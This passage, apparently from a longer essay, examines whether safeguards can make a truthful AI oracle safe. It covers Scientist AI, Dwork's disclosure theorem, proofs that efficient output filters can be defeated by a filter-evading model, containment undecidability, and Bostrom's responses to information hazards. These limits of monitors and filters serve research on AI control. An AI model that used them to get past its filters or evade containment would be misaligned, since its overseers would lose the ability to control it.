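The guardrail is part of a design called Scientist AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues are developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit he helps to lead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. LawZero compares it to an ideal scientist who makes predictions without caring how things turn out.

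Two features of the training are meant to prevent the system from acquiring goals. The training data distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The developers also never reward the system for what happens after people read its predictions. This serves much the same purpose as the counterfactual oracle's reward rule, without requiring the operators to hide any answers. The design is still incomplete, because the 2026 paper specifies what the data-sorting step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

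Users act on the system's answers, so in the 2025 paper Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it to predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. They also propose a guardrail to withhold predictions that would influence the world unethically, for example by changing an election result.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgements about each. If 1% of possible predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

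One correct answer may be enough to create an information hazard, so the theorem offers no protection against people who misuse true answers. Its stated scope excludes harm by people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) repeats this limit for a general audience.

Bengio and colleagues had already written in their 2025 paper that preventing misuse would take further measures: guardrails derived from Scientist AI, security around its use, and laws. A user could ask Scientist AI how to build a dangerous new weapon, carry out the first step, report the result and ask what to do next. The system would then be guiding a plan even though it had no goal of its own. Bengio also told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is why LawZero has a board to help with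 such decisions.

The hazard from Scientist AI's answers would depend partly on how much it explains. A bare probability takes about 10 bits, which is too short to convey most data or ideas, but an attacker could still use it to choose which option to try. The system can also return the statements it used to reach the probability, and LawZero expects it to propose hypotheses in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. These explanations and hypotheses can contain dangerous ideas, but much of the system's usefulness would come from them.

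## Which hazards remain in any useful truthful answer?

An oracle's hypothesis can be dangerous for the same reason that it is useful. A safeguard that removes the danger but keeps the usefulness may be impossible, or nobody may have thought of one yet. Computer scientists have proved three theorems that bear on whether such a safeguard is possible, but the theorems are about databases, language models and computer programs, so each must be adapted before it applies to an oracle. Two of them are also weaker than their papers' titles suggest.

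### A height that nobody published

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet this standard in general. Dwork and Naor gave a fuller version of the proof in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010).

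In their example, a woman called Terry Gross keeps her exact height secret. An adversary has heard that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, which tells him little because he doesn't know the average. A database then publishes women's average heights by nationality. If the Lithuanian average is 66 inches, he can work out that she is 64 inches tall.

"Differential Privacy" (Dwork, 2006) gives the example of someone who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can work out Gross's height from a database that gives the average, even if her data isn't in it, so she can't protect herself by withholding her data. An oracle that truthfully stated the average height of Lithuanian women would expose her in the same way, and a filter that checked the answer would find nothing about her in it.

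### From one height to any useful answer

The general proof uses a useful answer as the key to an encrypted message. Suppose an oracle is about to publish the size of a country's wheat harvest, 481,207 tonnes, and no outsider can guess any of the six digits. An insider knows this figure and the combination of a shopkeeper's safe, 935164. He adds the two numbers digit by digit, dropping the tens, and gives a thief the result, 316361.

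Before the oracle answers, the thief's note doesn't help him find the safe's code, because every code is still equally likely. Once the harvest figure is public, he subtracts it from the note digit by digit to get the code and opens the safe.

Dwork and Naor compare two people who both have the note, only one of whom also sees the release. The first finds the secret more often than the second, and the difference between their probabilities is at least

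Δ = 1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^−ℓ)

The secret is ℓ bits long. The chance that the database holds no such secret is at most γ, the chance of finding one from the release without the note is at most μ, and ε is a small error in the coding. If γ, μ and ε are each 0.01 and the secret is 20 bits long, the difference is about 0.97.

The theorem requires the answer to be hard to guess, which is how Dwork and Naor formalize usefulness. An answer has n bits of unpredictability if nobody can guess it with a better chance than 1 in 2^n. To hide a secret of ℓ bits, the proof needs 3ℓ bits of unpredictability plus a margin, which is about 13 bits when ε is 0.01. A 20-bit safe code therefore needs an answer with about 73 bits. The harvest example needs only 20 bits because its digits are perfectly random.

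Blurring the answer doesn't remove the problem. Dwork and Naor show that the note still works despite small errors in the release, as long as the release is unpredictable enough. Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, but a database has no such key, since any user may also be the adversary. The lock maker and the thief would likewise read the same published answer, unless the oracle's operators restricted who could see it.

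### How much harm does this prove?

Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived" and warn readers not to conclude that limiting disclosure is pointless. The insider in the harvest example could have told the thief the code directly. The theorem matters more where the outside knowledge comes from an innocent source, as when an acquaintance compares two women's heights.

The proof is also hard to apply to an oracle's most original answers, because whoever writes the note has to know in advance what the release will reveal, and nobody could know this about a discovery that only the oracle can make. But people often know how two facts are related without knowing either one. For example, a man's neighbours may know that he has an identical twin. If the twin publishes an oracle's finding that he carries a gene for a fatal disease, the neighbours learn that the man almost certainly carries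 it too.

The theorem shows that an answer which tells people something new can harm someone, depending on what others already know about him. The harm may be minor, because the theorem covers whatever the analyst counts as a breach of privacy, even the disclosure of a person's height. It therefore gives no reason to expect a catastrophe.

A blog post about the theorem, *cynthia dwork and a brilliant idea* (2015), asks what responsibility an organisation can reasonably bear when the harm also depends on somebody else's leak. Dwork's response was to replace the absolute standard with a relative one. A randomised procedure K is differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ by one person and any set S of possible outputs,

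Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

The designers choose the number ε, and a smaller ε gives more protection. Suppose an insurer that consults the database would have a 10% chance of refusing a woman cover if her data were not in it. With ε = 0.1, adding her data can raise that chance to at most 11.05%. The insurer may still refuse her, but her own data is unlikely to be the reason.

This guarantee would suit an oracle that answers statistical questions from private records, though it weakens quickly for groups. For 50 people with ε = 0.1, the factor is e^5, or about 148. The guarantee can't help the lock maker, because it works by making each person's effect on the answer very small. The shared spring is one fact about one lock, and an answer that barely depended on it would not tell the maker what to repair.

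### Harm that no efficient filter can detect

The published average was harmless until someone combined it with outside knowledge. But a filter can fail even when the output is harmful by itself, as Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

They prove that for any language model, there is a second model that takes about as long to run and whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. A filter counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task. The filter sees both the question and the answer, and may run for longer than the model.

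The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but take a chosen amount of time to solve, even with many computers. Cryptographers have proposed several, but their security depends on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

If a filter can't tell a harmful model's answers from a harmless model's, it will block about the same share of each. To stop 99% of the harmful model's answers, it would have to block about 99% of the harmless model's.

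However, the theorem proves only that such a model and such a standard of harm exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge, as with a known nerve agent. Their concern is outputs whose consequences are hard to see, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude certain kinds of client.

The theorem also has little bearing on deliberate misuse. If no efficient filter can detect the danger in an answer, a thief with similar computers and no special knowledge can't detect it either, so he can't pick out harmful answers to exploit. The harm has to come as a surprise to the reader, as it might to a company that adopts the business plan in good faith.

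The harmful model in the proof is built to defeat filters, whereas a truthful oracle that cooperates with its filter could say what effects its answer is likely to have. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that uses such help. Ball and colleagues describe the models in their related results on filtering questions as contrived, but add that weaknesses cryptographers thought artificial have led to real attacks, including a theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016. This is a fair warning about models that people can't trust, but the oracle here is assumed to be truthful.

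Ball and colleagues also criticise the proposal to have one Scientist AI check the experiments that another suggests. They argue that even a stronger checker may miss dangerous suggestions, and that if the first system is trustworthy, it is unclear why anyone would need the second. The first argument seems right for an untrusted system. But a checker could still be useful when the first system is trustworthy, because somebody could misuse a true answer and the checker could look for that risk.

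Experiments provide only weak evidence that the rate of harm has a permanent floor. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that more filtering effort lowered the rate of harmful outputs from real models, but the rate levelled off above zero. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs may have been harmless text that contained those keywords.

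### No program can check every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, make a broader claim. They prove that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program will harm people. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that such a checker exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
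3. The new program is harmful if and only if T finishes.
4. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the checker can't exist.

For example, Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program tests the even numbers one by one and opens a gas valve if it finds an exception. To decide whether the program is dangerous, the checker would have to settle the conjecture, and it would also have to settle every other question that someone could write into a program this way.

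Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can run any program on any input and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that no procedure can always stop the machine when it would do harm and otherwise let it run. They concede that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, but not zero.

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem rules out a method for checking arbitrary programs, while engineers want to check particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Yampolskiy had already noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the argument applies only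 to arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They argue that restricting the class of programs can't help with a superintelligence, because a machine needs a fully general programming language and the state of the world as input to solve problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER answers that engineers could design even a very capable system not to run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but other people can still predict much of what that person will do.

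CSER's reply is logically sound, because a problem with no general solution may still be easy in the cases that matter, and the theorem doesn't show that useful oracles are among the hard cases. But CSER also warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice, so its reply doesn't show that anyone can check a superintelligent oracle.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and argue for designs that are certain to halt. Limiting an oracle to a fixed number of computing steps guarantees that it halts, which removes the obstacle that the undecidability proof relies on. But the limit doesn't show which of the oracle's answers are harmful.

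A real computer also has finite memory, which makes the theorem less relevant to any single machine. A machine with 20 bits of memory has only 1,048,576 possible states. If it runs alone for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will never finish, so a checker could always tell whether it will finish. But a machine with one kilobyte of memory (8,000 bits) has about 10^2408 states, and no checker could search through them all. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the impossibility to checkers that must work for every finite hardware configuration, and considers systems that modify themselves.

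### What changes when the output is text

Alfonseca and colleagues deal with programs that act, but an oracle only writes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a closely related theorem about text. In the paper, a policy is a fixed set of forbidden outputs, and a perfect guard is a program that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if some program can decide, for every text, whether it is forbidden.

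A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a policy against false statements of arithmetic, or against programs that would do something harmful when run, does not. Every guard enforcing such a policy makes infinitely many mistakes, and a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many harmless texts.

Even infinitely many mistakes may not matter in practice. A guard could in principle judge every text of up to a million pages correctly and make all its mistakes on longer ones. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error, and that perfect enforcement is possible when outputs have a maximum length. The guard could then look up the right verdict for each text in a table.

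That table would be enormous, because 26 letters and a space make about 10^143 possible texts of 100 characters. A perfect guard can therefore exist even if nobody could build it. Amer and colleagues cite Ball and colleagues to show that there may be no efficient filter even where a perfect one exists.

Someone would also have to fill in the table. Amer and colleagues take the policy as given. But the sentence "the latch and the bolt share one spring" is harmless to one reader and useful to another, so no fixed set of forbidden texts is right for both. For most of an oracle's hazards, writing the policy is probably harder than computing whether a text breaks it.

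### When the useful part is the dangerous part

None of the three theorems shows that every useful answer carries a grave hazard, and it would be surprising if one did. For example, a true answer to "Will it rain here tomorrow?" helps a farmer and is of almost no use to a burglar.

The hazard is hard to remove when honest and dishonest readers need the same fact. A lock maker who asks the oracle about a faulty lock can do without most of the answer, but needs the repair, which reveals the fault. Such an answer still carries an idea hazard, or an attention hazard if the idea was already public. It also carries a signalling hazard if outsiders learn that the maker asked. Whether this justifies blocking the answer depends on how much harm the fact could do, which none of the theorems measures.

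### Often the best response is none

Bostrom ends his catalogue of hazards by discussing how to respond to them. He first suggests that in many cases people should carry on as if the hazard did not exist. The benefits of information may outweigh its harms by so much that society still invests too little in finding and spreading it, even after accounting for the hazards. Ignorance also has dangers, which are often greater than those of knowledge.

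People can also tolerate a hazard and insure against the losses. If the lock maker expects its recall notice to cause ten extra burglaries, with losses of $5,000 each, it can set aside $50,000 to compensate the victims. This works for harms that money can roughly repair. Bostrom adds that people can avoid some hazards by putting less effort into finding the information, much as someone who dislikes spoilers can stop reading film reviews. An oracle's operators could likewise choose not to ask some questions, without censoring any answers.

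Some hazards shrink when people get more information. Bob, who obeys whatever his scripture commands, is in danger once he learns that a passage tells him to drink sea water. He might be safe if he also heard good reasons to doubt that he must obey every passage.

Partial information can also harm a market. Suppose half of the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 to buyers and half are worth $2,000, but neither buyers nor sellers know which. Every car sells for about $6,000. An oracle then tells only the sellers which cars are good. Owners of good cars now want at least $8,000, but buyers, who still can't tell the cars apart, won't pay more than $6,000. The good cars disappear from the market, and the rest sell for $2,000. If the oracle gives buyers the same information, the good cars can sell again, for between $8,000 and $10,000.

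A filter that blocked the oracle's answer to the sellers would prevent this harm, but publishing the answer is better because buyers also learn what they are paying for.

More information doesn't always help. Suppose 100 people each have a 10% chance of needing a treatment that costs $10,000, so insurance costs each of them about $1,000. If an oracle tells everyone, including the insurer, which ten will fall ill, those ten can no longer buy cover for less than $10,000. For this kind of problem, Bostrom proposes a policy change, such as publicly funded health care for everyone, which works however much people know about their own health.

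For hazards of distraction and bias, he suggests choosing the format and context of the information carefully. An oracle's operators can give risks as counts instead of vivid stories, or send a technical answer to the engineers who need it and a plain summary to everyone else.

### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy often benefits the people who control it. Bostrom quotes "The Weapon of Openness", a 1992 essay in which Arthur Kantrowitz wrote that access to deeper secrets brings higher status, and that for many insiders "access to classified information is the chief source of their power". Such people will tend to believe that publication endangers national security. Kantrowitz argued that, at least in peacetime, openness would make a country stronger even if its rivals did not adopt it, and even if military strength were all that mattered.

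The people who run an oracle's filter would be insiders of this kind, with far more valuable secrets. A reviewer who reads about a cheap new battery before the public does could make a fortune on the stock market. A company could block an answer that embarrassed it by claiming the answer was dangerous, and outsiders couldn't check that claim without seeing the answer.

This is a strong argument for having outsiders review a filter's decisions, but a weaker one for having no filter. Kantrowitz was writing about rivalry between countries, in which openness gives away an advantage but may also improve a country's own research. The same trade-off doesn't clearly apply to the genome of a pathogen that would kill people in every country.

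Bostrom also mentions what he calls a norm hazard. Norms of seeking and reporting the truth are valuable but fragile, and they may weaken if people make exceptions whenever the truth is inconvenient. He suggests that this may be the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry. Someone who accepts this reason is defending openness on the ground that it is dangerous to spread the information that exceptions are acceptable.

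### When the harm could be catastrophic

Bostrom thinks that future science may produce information whose misuse could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. He describes two possible attitudes to this risk without choosing between them. One is to stay loyal to free inquiry because it has brought great benefits and attempts to control it are dangerous. The other is to consider which fields of knowledge to promote, leave alone or even impede. He says that outsiders, who are less prejudiced, would need to take part in those decisions because scholars tend to favour their own fields.

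The case for withholding an answer rests on the size of the possible loss. Suppose an oracle's answer would save 10,000 lives over ten years, but has a one in a million chance of leading to a plague that kills all 8 billion people. Expected deaths are 8,000, so releasing the answer is narrowly better. If the chance is two in a million, expected deaths are 16,000 and withholding is better. The case for withholding is much stronger if we also count the future generations who would never live after an extinction.

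Nobody can reliably distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a two-in-a-million chance, so the operators would have to act on a rough judgement about whether an answer brings anybody closer to mass killing. Most answers about locks, wheat or bridges clearly don't, so the calculation gives no reason to interfere with them.

People can't take back an answer once they release it, so a delay can be worthwhile even when a permanent ban is not. In the example with a one in a million chance, a year's delay leads to 1,000 deaths. If researchers could use that year to learn whether the danger was real, and withhold the answer only if it was, the delay would prevent 8,000 expected deaths.

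An oracle also answers many questions, so small risks add up. If it gave a million answers and each carried an independent one in a million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. A risk that seems negligible for one scientific paper may therefore be too high to accept for every answer an oracle gives.

Amer and colleagues argue that restricting answers can also create danger, by withholding a warning, a remedy, or the information people need to discover that the restriction is wrong. A filter that blocked every detailed answer about a new virus might also block the design of a vaccine. If natural outbreaks are more likely than deliberate ones, such a filter could easily cause more deaths than it prevented.

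Amer and colleagues therefore want anyone who proposes a restriction to assess its possible downsides and to identify people with the information, time and authority to challenge it. Such a challenge would be hardest to arrange for the most dangerous answers, because each additional reviewer has to read the answer to judge whether it should stay secret. A partial solution is to show these reviewers the question and the reasons for blocking the answer first, and the answer itself only if those reasons seem inadequate.
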